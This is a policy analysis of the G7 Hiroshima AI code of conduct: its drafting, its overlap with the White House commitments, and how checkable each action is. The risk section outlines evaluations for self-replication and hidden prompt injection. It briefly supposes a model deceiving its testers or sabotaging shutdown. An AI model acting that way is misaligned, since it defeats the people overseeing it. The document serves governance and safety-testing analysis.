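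The eleventh principle is the only wholly new one, though ministers had prepared for it in September by saying they would keep considering copyright and data protection as part of the principles. The G7's privacy regulators had also stated on 21 June that developers and providers of generative AI had to obey existing law, as 上河辺 reports. The new principle addresses the stage when a company collects the text and images on which it trains a model. The ten September elements had mostly concerned later stages, once a company has a model to test, protect or release.

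### The October consultation

Japan took the draft ideas to a wider audience in early October at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting in Kyoto. The forum listed nine speakers for its session on AI. Three of them, Nick Clegg, Kent Walker and Vint Cerf, worked for Meta or Google. Officials from three countries outside the G7, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, also spoke. The list included no consumer or civil rights group.

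On 13 October the European Commission opened a survey on a full draft of the principles, which G7 ministers had agreed to release for comment. The Commission asked how important each principle was, how compliance could be monitored and what was missing, according to *EC launches survey on G7 principles on generative AI*, published by Moody's. The law firm Wiggin noted that the Commission wanted the answers to inform its position in the remaining G7 talks on the code. The Commission kept the survey separate from the AI Act negotiations.

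The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) already had eleven principles. The fourth included incident reporting, the eighth no longer contained the word "environmental", and the tenth contained "where appropriate". Governments had therefore made the main changes since September before the survey opened, so its respondents cannot have caused them.

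The G7 did revise the draft in the 17 days before the leaders' statement, and most of the notable revisions loosened it:

- **Scope.** The draft covered "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI". The final text covers "the most advanced" systems, so a developer of a middling model can reasonably argue that it falls outside.
- **Training data.** The heading of the eleventh principle had been "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits". Audits disappeared, as did a call for safeguards on data that could give a model harmful capabilities.
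- **Watermarks.** The draft wanted watermarks or other data on a file's origin to identify the model but leave out information about the user. In the final text this data "need not" include user information, which means that it may.
- **Human rights.** The draft told organizations not to develop or deploy systems that "violate human rights". The final text drops this phrase, though it still rules out "substantial risks" to human rights.

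A few additions went in the other direction. For example, the G7 added evaluation reports to the list of information that developers should share. The code also encouraged safeguards for privacy and copyrighted material, which restored some of what the eleventh principle had lost.

The wording does not show who asked for any of this. Companies had an obvious interest in a narrower scope and fewer audits, but so did governments wary of regulation, and "where technically feasible" may simply reflect that watermarks work better on some kinds of content than others. CERRE's reply to the survey provides one small test of its influence. Malgieri and Kamath report that the think tank asked the G7 to adapt the AI Act's risk-based approach, with tiered but limited duties for high-risk uses, and to promote "AI adequacy" to bring national rules closer together. The final principles contain neither the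 tiers nor the adequacy idea. They do call for a risk-based approach and wider consultation, which CERRE also wanted, but so did the draft.

A larger gap in the consultation was that the Commission asked about the five-page draft principles but not about the text of the eight-page code, which is far more detailed. The draft did not include the code's list of specific dangers to test for, including help with chemical and biological weapons. Members of the public could suggest such a list in the survey, but they had no wording to comment on.

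### The leaders' statement of 30 October

Japan had expected to send a final report to the leaders in November or December, according to Access Partnership. The G7 published its texts in October, before Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, which the leaders mentioned in their statement. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The G7 did not explain its timing, but a code released after the British summit would have drawn less attention.

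The final principles show signs of haste. They still contain a promise to "elaborate an international code of conduct", carried over from the draft, although the G7 published the code the same day.

In a short statement, the G7 leaders "welcomed" the two documents and called on developers to commit to the code. They also gave ministers until the end of the year to finish the wider policy framework and write a plan for continuing the process. They asked for consultation beyond the G7, including with developing countries, which had seen the texts only late in the drafting.

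European officials presented the outcome as an extension of their own policy. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said that the code reflected "EU values" and asked developers to sign it as soon as possible, according to *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). The Commission described the code as an international complement to the binding AI Act. In a longer version of the release, it said that the first signatories would follow "in the near future".

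### The December framework

The ministers met by video again on 1 December, with Japan's communications minister, Junji Suzuki, chairing the AI discussion. They adopted what they called the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. As Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023) sets out, it has four parts:

- the OECD's September report;
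- the guiding principles, in one version for developers and another for all AI actors;
- the code of conduct;
- joint projects, such as research on countering disinformation.

Most of this was already public. The main addition was the version of the principles for all AI actors, which the ministers had promised in September. It largely repeated the developers' version. The G7 (2023) asked everyone involved with advanced AI to apply the same eleven principles "when and as relevant and appropriate", but acknowledged that only developers could carry out some of them. The ministers specified that users of open-source systems were not exempt.

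They also wrote a twelfth principle, on the responsible use of advanced AI. It asks people and organizations to improve their knowledge of AI, including how it can spread disinformation, and to help others do the same where appropriate. It also encourages them to share information about new risks and vulnerabilities.

This did little to help the bank or hospital that had been waiting since September. A hospital can train its staff and report faults to its supplier, but it cannot test a foundation model during development or secure weights it does not hold. The ministers did not sort the eleven principles by role, so each organization has to work out which ones apply to it. The G7 wrote much more detailed rules for developers, but for everyone else it mostly returned to the approach of the OECD's 2019 principles.

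The ministers called the framework the "first successful international framework" to combine guiding principles and a code of conduct. The claim to be first is defensible, since the OECD's principles came without a code. But it was too early to call the framework successful, because the code had been published only a month before and a list of organizations committed to it was still only planned.

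The work plan was meant to keep the process going under Italy's presidency in 2024. The G7 would seek support from other governments, press more developers to commit to the code and continue joint projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO. A new website would list the organizations that had committed. The ministers also planned to work with the OECD and others to develop a "proposal to introduce monitoring tools and mechanisms", but set no date for it.

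## What the code asks developers to do

The Guiding Principles and the code have the same eleven headings, apart from a few words in the fifth. The principles have a paragraph or two of general guidance under each heading. The code repeats most of this guidance and adds instructions. On security, for example, the principles suggest protecting model weights, while the code also covers where to store them, who should have access and how to detect a dishonest employee. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) also describes the principles as general and the code as specific instructions for developers.

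The code is less strict than the principles on the transparency of training data, although it is longer and appears more demanding. Under the principles, developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets". The code lists transparency only as one of the data measures that a developer "could" take. A company that worked from the code alone would miss the stronger recommendation.

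### Whom the code addresses

The G7 wrote the code for organizations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it. The code sets no numerical threshold, so a developer cannot calculate whether its model is among "the most advanced". By contrast, the American executive order of 30 October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, 2024).

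Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably kept the definition loose so that it could adapt to new technology. They note that nobody has settled which criteria to use, such as computing power, dataset size or the kinds of input and output. For example, a firm that retrains another company's model on medical records has developed something, but it could reasonably argue that the advanced system is the other company's. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which ministers added in December, would cover that firm in any case, but the code's detailed instructions would not.

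The G7 calls the code a "living document" and promised to review and update it "as necessary", but it set no date for a review and no procedure for proposing changes. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, keeps a record of the process, *Hiroshima AI Process*, which runs to May 2026 and lists no revised code. That month the OECD launched a second version of its questionnaire on the code (OECD (2026)). The new version still follows the eleven actions of 2023.

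### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, three months before the code, President Biden announced voluntary commitments on AI by seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration had consulted 20 governments, including those of every other G7 country, and wanted the commitments to support the Hiroshima process. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

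The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full the eight commitments the companies made. In it, the administration also promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Parts of the G7 code come almost word for word from this text. Both documents call for insider protections like those for a company's "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", mention that dangerous cyber capabilities can have "useful defensive applications", and specify that data on the origin of AI-made content "need not include" information about the user. The American text is older, and wording this specific is unlikely to match by chance.

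| White House commitment | G7 action | What the G7 changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models with internal and external red-teaming | 1 | Extended testing to the system's whole life; added records of data and decisions |
| 2. Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | Added incident reports |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 6 | Added physical security and protection for algorithms, servers and datasets |
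| 4. Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 2 | Added monitoring for misuse; made rewards optional |
| 5. Mark AI-made audio and images | 7 | Widened to all content, but only "where technically feasible" |
| 6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do | 3 | Added risks to human rights, and instructions for use |
| 7. Prioritize research on societal risks | 8 | Added security, disinformation and environmental harm; dropped the promise to empower trust and safety teams |
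| 8. Develop AI for society's greatest challenges | 9 | Linked the work to the UN's development goals; added consultation with community groups |
| No separate commitment | 5 | Added governance and risk management policies |
| No separate commitment | 10 | Added international technical standards |
| No separate commitment | 11 | Added training data, personal data and copyright |

The White House text mentions standards and privacy only within other commitments. The G7 code gives each its own action, which fits the interest ministers showed in standards at Takasaki and in data protection in September.

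The American companies made their commitments by name, so anyone can ask whether Microsoft, for example, has kept its word. Bommasani and colleagues observed in early 2024 that companies had not signed up to the G7 code in that way.

The code reaches further than the White House commitments in one respect, because it makes no exception for existing models and several of its actions apply after release. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, which excluded OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. For the companies that joined in September, they covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. OpenAI therefore had not committed to the White House to offer rewards for finding flaws in GPT-4, but the G7's call to monitor systems after release arguably covered GPT-4 from the day the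 code came out.

Because the code overlaps heavily with the American commitments, research on those commitments is a useful guide to what outsiders can check under the code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. A company received a zero on an indicator when the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It might still have done the work, since companies had mostly not promised to publish anything about it.

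### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Under Action 1, developers should find and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Their own staff and independent outsiders should both test the system, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make it fail or do harm. They should test in a secure environment at several points, particularly before release, and developers should address any problems the tests reveal. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk for testers to consider, including biased output and help with making weapons.

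Developers should also document their tests and try to make their data, processes and decisions traceable. If a chatbot began giving out people's home addresses, for instance, good records would let engineers find the dataset that contained the addresses and the reason for using it.

The G7 did not specify how many testers a company needs, how long they should work or what result should stop a release. The code aims to prevent systems from posing "unreasonable risks" but leaves developers to define these. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the questionnaire for organizations applying the code, requires companies to explain their definitions.

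An outsider can see whether a company has published test results and named its external testers, but can't easily tell how hard the testers tried. It is often unclear even which risks the testing covered. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming in every risk area listed in the White House commitments.

Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release and respond to them. The G7 encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to consider helping users and other outsiders report problems, for example through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

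Outsiders can easily check whether a company offers a bounty, because it has to advertise one for it to work. The G7 weakened the American text most clearly on bounties. The White House signatories committed to setting up bounties, contests or prizes, or to including AI in their existing programs, while the code only encourages developers to "consider" such steps. Even under the firmer American wording, eight of the 16 companies scored zero, which Wang and colleagues found surprising given how much a company gains from publicizing a bounty. They also cite research suggesting that outside testers may hold back for fear of legal action. The G7 did not ask developers to promise not to sue people who report flaws in good faith.

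The internal part of action 2 is much harder to observe. A company may never mention that it detected and stopped a fraud ring that was using its model, and outsiders usually learn about monitoring only when it fails.

### Public reports, shared information and risk policies

Under action 3, a developer should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The G7 suggests four kinds of content:

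- details of tests for risks to safety, security, society and human rights;
- what the system can do, and limits that affect its proper use;
- an assessment of its effects and risks, such as bias or threats to privacy;
- the results of red-teaming to decide whether it was ready to leave development.

The developer should keep the report up to date and make it clear enough for businesses and users to interpret the system's output. An outsider can check all of this at a basic level by looking for the report and comparing it with the list. Companies already do some of this for commercial reasons. All 16 that Wang and colleagues scored had described what their models could do, which helps sell them.

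A company could fully follow action 3 and still publish reports that disclose nothing about how it made its model. Bommasani and colleagues compared several government texts with 100 indicators of transparency about foundation models. The G7 code matched 12 of them, compared with seven for the White House commitments and 30 for the EU's AI Act, which was not yet final. Of the code's 12, seven concern the model, five concern its use, and none concerns the data, labour or computing used to build it.

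Even the test results in a report can mislead readers. Bommasani and colleagues cite Google's comparison of its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Google gave Gemini 32 sample questions and prompted it to reason step by step, while GPT-4's score came from a test with five sample questions and no such prompt. The G7 asks for "meaningful information" but gives no rules on how to run or present such tests. Habuka and Socol de la Osa recommend a standard format, partly so that readers can compare companies.

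Under Action 4, developers should share evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers. For example, a company that discovered a way to trick its chatbot into writing malicious software could warn competitors whose models might have the same weakness. Developers should protect intellectual property when they share information. They should also join or set up groups that work on shared standards and good practice.

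Outsiders can check little beyond whether a company belongs to such a group, and membership indicates very little about how much the company shares. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues got the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven got the point for a forum that shared information on risks. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

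Under Action 5, a developer should have written policies on governance and risk management. These should set out how it identifies, assesses and prevents risks, who is accountable, and how it treats personal data, users' prompts and the system's output. The developer should update the risk policies regularly and train its staff to follow them.

These policies are useful even to outsiders, who cannot watch staff apply them. If a policy requires a senior safety officer to approve every release, journalists and former employees can compare that requirement with what happened. But the G7 did not set any minimum content, so a company can avoid this scrutiny by writing its policy in general terms.

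### Security of the weights

Action 6 covers protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage. Thieves could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer could not take the copy back. The G7 therefore wants developers to store and work with model weights in a secure environment that few people can access. Developers should also assess their cybersecurity risks, have a process for managing vulnerabilities, review their defences regularly, and run a "robust insider threat detection program", for example by limiting access to unreleased weights.

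The code does not discuss developers that publish their weights on purpose, as Meta did with its Llama 2 model. It aims to prevent "unsanctioned release" and unauthorized access, which suggests that developers remain free to publish. They would still have to guard the weights until release, and their own servers afterwards.

The action on security is probably the most detailed and also the hardest to check. Describing defences fully would help thieves, so some secrecy is justified. Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence at 11 of the 16 companies, and the average score was 17%. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program against insider risks. Some scores were low because a few signatories did little model development and had few weights to protect. But every indicator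 was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

### Marking AI-made content

Under action 7, developers should help people recognize AI-generated content. One method is a watermark, a pattern in an image, sound or text that software can detect. Another is provenance data, a record attached to a file that shows where the file came from. The record should identify the service or model that made the content. Developers should also try to build tools for checking whether their system produced a given item, and the G7 encourages them to use labels that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

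This action is unusually easy to test from outside. Anyone with access to an image generator can make a picture, look for the mark, and check whether it survives cropping or compression. Wang and colleagues found that companies averaged 92% on the matching White House commitment, but that figure includes companies that made no audio or images and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of the eight followed an industry standard for provenance data from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and six sat on its steering committee.

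These scores may overstate how well developers follow action 7. The White House commitment covers only audio and visual content, but the G7 refers to content in general, which includes text. Text is harder to mark because it has less room to hide a pattern and a reader can rewrite it. A developer could cite the phrase "where technically feasible" to justify leaving its text unmarked.

### Research, social priorities and standards

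Actions 8, 9 and 10 concern what a developer does for the wider world rather than how it builds a particular system.

Action 8 asks developers to carry out or fund research on reducing risks and to invest in tools that reduce them. The G7's list of suitable subjects includes human rights, children's safety, privacy and disinformation. Action 9 asks developers to prioritize systems that address problems in areas such as climate change, health and education. It also asks them to support digital literacy and consult community groups on which problems matter most. Action 10 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them.

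Outsiders can count a developer's research papers, grants and seats on standards committees. But they can't tell whether the developer has prioritized this work without knowing how it spends the rest of its money, and the G7 did not ask for budgets. A developer can also list work it would have done anyway, such as a medical product it planned to sell.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the American text, in which companies promised to protect children without saying how. They gave Meta the point for working with two child protection organizations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. But none of the 16 companies got the point for helping citizens understand the technology and its limits. Action 9 of the G7 code includes this goal in almost the same words.

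Standards offer a firmer test, at least in principle, because an auditor can check whether a company follows a published standard. In October 2023, however, there were fewer standards to adopt. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organizations should manage AI, came out only that December.

### Training data, privacy and copyright

Action 11 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful bias. They could also use training methods that protect privacy, or test that a model does not reveal confidential information. The G7 encourages safeguards for privacy and intellectual property, including copyrighted material, but doesn't describe any. A developer might let publishers opt out of having their work used for training, or only block the model from reproducing long passages of a book.

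People outside the company can look for evidence of what the model was trained on by asking it for personal details or for the text of a well-known novel. If the model reproduces this material, it was probably in the training data, but it may have been there even if the model does not reproduce it. To find out what the model learned from, outsiders would need at least an outline of the training data. The code does not request one, even though the principles favour transparency about datasets. A novelist who suspects that a company trained on her books would have to rely on the law.

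### How firm the wording is

The code uses "must" only once, in the preamble, to describe states' obligations under human rights law, and never applies it to developers. The table below counts four types of phrase in the heading and text of each action. The count for "commit to" includes one instance of "a commitment to". The last column counts qualifications such as "where appropriate" and "as appropriate", but not ordinary adjectives, as in "appropriate measures".

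| Action | "should" | "commit to" | "encouraged to" | "where appropriate" and variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing and risk reduction | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Monitoring after release | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Public reports | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Information sharing | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Risk policies | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6. Security | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Marking content | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8. Research | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
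| 9. Global challenges | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Technical standards | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 11. Data and copyright | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 5 | 8 | 16 |

Actions 10 and 11 are nearly optional. In action 10, the G7 only encourages developers to act, and qualifies this with "where appropriate". In action 11, it uses "should" only for obeying the law, which developers have to do anyway.

Action 6 is probably the firmest, even though it uses "should" only once. The G7 mostly wrote it as plain statements of what security includes, and it has no "where appropriate". Its measures are also specific enough that an auditor with access to the company could check for them. Actions 1 and 3 come next, with ten uses of "should" between them. Three of those in action 1 are weaker because they tell developers to "seek to" or "endeavor to" do something, so a company can comply by trying.

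Some of the code's actions are firmly worded but vague about what developers should do. Under action 8, organizations "commit to" research, but almost any safety research would count. Action 9 asks them, without qualification, to prioritize the world's greatest challenges, but it would be very hard to prove that a company had failed to do so.

"Commit to" is odd wording for a document that no company had signed. It probably came from the White House text, in which companies were making commitments. Action 1 also refers to "organizations making these commitments". These passages are most naturally read as applying to organizations that choose to endorse the code, and as advice for everyone else.

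Some of this flexibility is justified. A university laboratory cannot run the same security operation as Google, and a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish. But the code also lets developers leave things out without saying so. The G7 could have asked them to give a reason whenever they decided that a measure was not appropriate. Bommasani and colleagues propose something similar for transparency reports, in which a company would keep the heading for any information it withheld and, if possible, explain why.

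Vague wording also makes it harder to judge developers that do publish. Two researchers on Wang's team separately scored the companies, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussion. Both looked for the same kind of evidence, using criteria the team had written because the commitments had none, and they blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous commitments. People assessing a company under the code would probably disagree at least as often, since the G7 used similar language and added more qualifications. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who support the code and want governments to build on it, also conclude that it is not yet specific enough to guide developers effectively.

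### One release, two companies

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a model that produces text and images. The models are about equally capable, and both companies want to announce that they follow the code.

Alder and Birch both use internal and external testers at more than one point, as action 1 asks. Alder begins testing six months before release. Its own red team works alongside three outside groups, including biologists who check whether the model could help someone make a weapon. They find that it can, so Alder delays the release by five weeks to fix the problem. Birch's engineers test their model for a few days halfway through development and for another week at the end, and an outside consultant then spends three days on it. Birch also considers weapons, but decides that a dozen questions are enough.

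Alder and Birch also prepare their data differently. Alder lets publishers opt out, checks whether the model repeats personal details, and writes a summary of its sources. Birch filters out phone numbers and relies on its lawyers' view that the rest of its data is legal. Action 11 mostly encourages data safeguards rather than requiring them, so Birch has not gone against it.

On security, Alder keeps its weights on an isolated system, requires two people to approve each use, and employs a team to look for suspicious behaviour by staff. Birch lets 20 engineers access the weights through a restricted server and has set an alert for large downloads. An alert probably does not amount to a "robust" insider threat program, so this is the weakest part of Birch's claim, and the part outsiders are least likely to see.

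On release day Alder publishes 80 pages, including tests that its model failed, and a risk policy listing the results that would halt a future release. Birch publishes five pages that cover the G7's suggested topics in general terms, with a two-page risk policy. Alder's images contain a watermark that survives cropping, and it offers the public a tool to detect it. Birch attaches provenance data that is lost in a screenshot, and says it is working on a detection tool.

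After release, Alder pays a bounty for reported flaws and warns other developers about new methods of misuse it finds. Birch has an email address for complaints and belongs to an industry forum, where it occasionally shares a test result. Both could answer "yes" to the OECD questionnaire's question about whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. Alder funds a permanent safety research team, works with local health workers to build a free tool for rural clinics, and helps draft a technical standard. Birch gives a university a small grant, offers schools a discount and a short guide to AI, and sends an engineer to one standards meeting a year.

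Birch could defend its announcement on nearly every action, even though it has done a small fraction of Alder's work. But a company that released its model without any outside testing, published no report and let all its staff copy the weights could not honestly claim to follow the code. This minimum is low, but Birch had to hire a consultant and write a report to meet it.

A customer comparing the two would notice the longer report, the better watermark and the bounty. But much of the difference in cost comes from months of testing and from security, which the customer has to take on trust. Alder therefore gets limited credit for its most expensive work unless it can prove it did that work.

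Actual claims can be looser than Birch's. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) quotes a November 2023 statement in which Anthropic supported the code and said that it "will inform our development and deployment practices". Anthropic scored 80% on the White House commitments, one of the better results. But a much less careful company could have issued the same statement, because the statement does not specify which of the eleven actions the company would carry out.

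## How the texts describe the risks of advanced AI

When the G7 leaders ordered talks on generative AI in May 2023, they mostly suggested discussing problems the technology was already causing. RTÉ summed up the topics as running "from copyright to disinformation". By 30 October the leaders had welcomed a code under which developers would check whether their systems could help someone build a nuclear weapon, or could copy themselves.

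The language had begun to change in September, when the G7 ministers wrote of "new risks and challenges for individuals, society and democratic values". They wanted developers to take "appropriate safety measures" and consider "societal risks" before release, but explained neither term. The misuse they explicitly opposed was using AI to undermine democratic values, suppress free expression or threaten human rights, and they did not mention weapons or cyberattacks. They also used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which the White House had put in the title of its voluntary commitments seven weeks earlier. Most of October's list of dangers came from those commitments.

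### The seven risks under action 1

Developers who endorse the code commit to "devote attention" to seven kinds of risk when they design their tests. The G7 gave examples of most of these risks but let developers choose the tests.

The list begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The concern is that a model could "lower barriers to entry" by helping people without the right training to make or obtain such a weapon. Because much of the relevant knowledge is already in libraries, an uplift trial is more informative than a test of whether the model has that knowledge. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of novices the internet and another group the internet plus the model. Both groups do the same planning task, or a harmless laboratory exercise that needs similar skills, and experts mark the results without knowing who had the model. Any difference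 between the groups is the model's contribution. Developers need to run the trial with the model's refusals switched off as well as on, because a thief who copied the weights could remove the refusals. These trials are slow and expensive, and finding no uplift among 50 students does not rule it out for a trained chemist.

Offensive cyber capabilities are easier to measure. A model might find a flaw in a program, write code to exploit it or run an attack across a network. Testers can give it software with a known flaw, or place it in a simulated company network with a file to steal, and record how far it gets. It is harder to decide what to do if the model succeeds, because a program's owner can use the same skill to find and repair the flaw.

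A model can endanger health and safety when it acts through other programs rather than only writing text. It might use one to open a valve or send an order to a pharmacy. The G7 mentions control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure. To see whether a model does something dangerous, testers can connect it to a simulated water plant, feed it false sensor readings or hide a malicious instruction in a document it has to read. But they can test only the connections they think of. If a customer later links the model to real pumps, the developer's results may no longer apply.

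The item on self-replication concerns a model copying itself without help. The model would have to obtain its own weights, pay for or break into a server, install the copy and start it, all before its operators intervened. Testers can set each step as a separate task on an isolated system, with dummy weights and fake passwords. Completing most of the steps is a warning sign, even if the model can't yet complete them all.

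The same item covers models "training other models", which is harder to interpret because the wording includes both worrying and routine uses. A system that trained its own successor without human review could pass on faults that nobody had noticed. But developers also routinely use models to train other models, as OpenAI did when it had one model score ChatGPT's answers. Testers could measure a model's ability to train a successor by giving it a training problem and a fixed amount of computing time, then comparing its result with an engineer's.

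The code of conduct next lists risks to society, communities and individuals, such as bias and breaches of the law. Testers can check for bias by giving a system the same job application hundreds of times, changing only the applicant's name, and comparing the ratings. A consistent gap between names is evidence of bias. Whether that bias is also illegal depends on the country, so a developer that sells across the G7 also needs lawyers to assess the results.

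The G7 gives disinformation and harm to privacy as examples of threats to democratic values and human rights. Testers can ask a model for fake news reports about an election in several languages, count how often it produces them and measure whether the reports persuade volunteers. However, the damage depends largely on who spreads the reports and how many people see them. A developer can learn this only after release, for example by looking for groups of accounts that produce the same political message. Privacy also appears in the item on bias and breaches of the law, so the seven risk categories overlap.

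The last item describes a risk that "a particular event could lead to a chain reaction" affecting up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". "Domain activity" is presumably a slip for "domain of activity", such as banking. The item does not mention AI, so readers have to infer how AI would cause the chain reaction. If most of a city's hospitals used one model to schedule staff and order drugs, a faulty update could disrupt them all at once. Trading programs that react to each other's sales could cause a similar cascade in a market. Testing a single model would not reveal either danger, because both arise from the links between organizations. The developer would have to find out who depends on its model and simulate a failure, using information that customers and competitors may not want to share.

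### The White House list

The White House commitments of July 2023 contain a list of five risks, and all five reappear in the code in the same order.

| Risk in the G7 code | White House list, July 2023 | What the G7 changed |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Added nuclear risks and a reference to non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Cyber capabilities | Added "offensive"; otherwise almost identical |
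| Health and safety | System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Made tool use an example of a wider risk; added critical infrastructure |
| Models copying themselves or training other models | Models copying themselves | Added training other models |
| Societal risks, including bias and breaches of the law | Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Added individuals, communities, and privacy and data protection law |
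| Threats to democratic values and human rights | None | New item |
| Chain reaction | None | New item |

Adding "nuclear" completed a familiar set of weapons but probably matters less in practice than the other changes, because the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting fissile material, which an AI system can't supply. The reference to critical infrastructure is more useful because it gives testers a specific target. The item on democratic values reflects concerns G7 governments had expressed since the spring.

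The G7 widened the list of risks but weakened the promise to address them. In July, the companies told the White House that they would give "significant attention" to all five risks. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version for eight more companies, has the same list but limits it to risks "relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". In the code, the G7 dropped "significant" and added "as appropriate". The September wording would let a company skip weapons testing for a model that only makes music, but "as appropriate" provides no similar criterion for deciding which tests to skip.

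### Where the chain-reaction item came from

The origin of the chain-reaction item appears to be undocumented. The item is not in either White House list, the ministers' September statement or the draft principles that the European Commission opened for comment in October. The G7 did not explain the item when it published the code.

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, one of the introductory passages that explain the law's purpose, contains almost the same words. It lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, including the whole G7 list. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so the recital cannot be the source of the G7 wording. It also repeats two slips from the G7 text, "domain activity" and "design acquisition". The White House had put a comma between "design" and "acquisition". The recital must therefore be based on the code or an earlier version of it.

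European negotiators may still have proposed the item in 2023. The code mentions "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for the most serious dangers of general-purpose models, and a chain reaction is a natural example of one. But any of the delegations could have borrowed the idea from financial regulators, who had long used "systemic risk" for failures that spread from one bank to others.

### What the list leaves out

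The code does not mention human extinction. The largest place it names is a city, although a pandemic started with an engineered virus could kill people on every continent. The item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers such a pandemic but does not describe its scale.

The code also does not refer to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. Self-replication is one way this could happen, but a model might also deceive its testers or sabotage an attempt to shut it down without copying itself.

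G7 governments did not object to discussing loss of control. Two days after they published the code, all of them endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted by the House of Lords Library, and acknowledges the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to a UK government press release. In the EU's later recital, the Bletchley phrase about control comes before the G7 list. The G7 may have left out loss of control simply because it was working from the White House list, which also omitted it.

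The code has no capability thresholds, which link test results to responses. For example, a company might decide to delay a model's release until better safeguards are ready if novices using the model complete twice as many steps of a weapons exercise as novices without it. The G7 asked only that test results "inform action to address the identified AI risks". It also created no duty to stop, and action 1 has no instructions for a developer that finds a serious risk it cannot reduce.

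### Development that is "not acceptable"

The closest thing to a prohibition is a sentence in the preamble. In it, the G7 calls it "not acceptable" to build or release advanced AI in a way that weakens democratic values, does particular harm to people or communities, would "facilitate terrorism", encourages criminals to misuse the technology, or creates "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights.

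The restriction applies to how an organization develops or uses AI rather than to particular kinds of system. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* noted that the EU was taking a different approach in its AI Act, with limits or bans on specific uses such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. Under the G7's wording, a company could argue that it is allowed to build a model with any capability, as long as it is careful enough.

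How careful developers need to be under the code depends mostly on the word "substantial", which the G7 did not define. A risk could be substantial because it is likely or because the harm would be enormous, and a developer could measure it before or after adding safeguards. Suppose a model can give useful advice on making a nerve agent, but a filter blocks 99 requests out of 100. The code does not settle whether the remaining risk is substantial. The developer could reasonably call it small, but a critic could reply that an attacker will ask 100 times.

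The code's terms for serious risk are confusing. Action 1 aims to prevent "unreasonable risks", while action 4 calls for developers to document systems that cause "significant risks to safety and society". Developers are also not supposed to deploy systems that pose "substantial" risks. If "significant" and "substantial" mean the same thing, the G7 wanted developers to document systems that they should not have deployed. "Substantial" is presumably meant to be worse, but the G7 did not define a scale. The common AI governance vocabulary that Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose would help.

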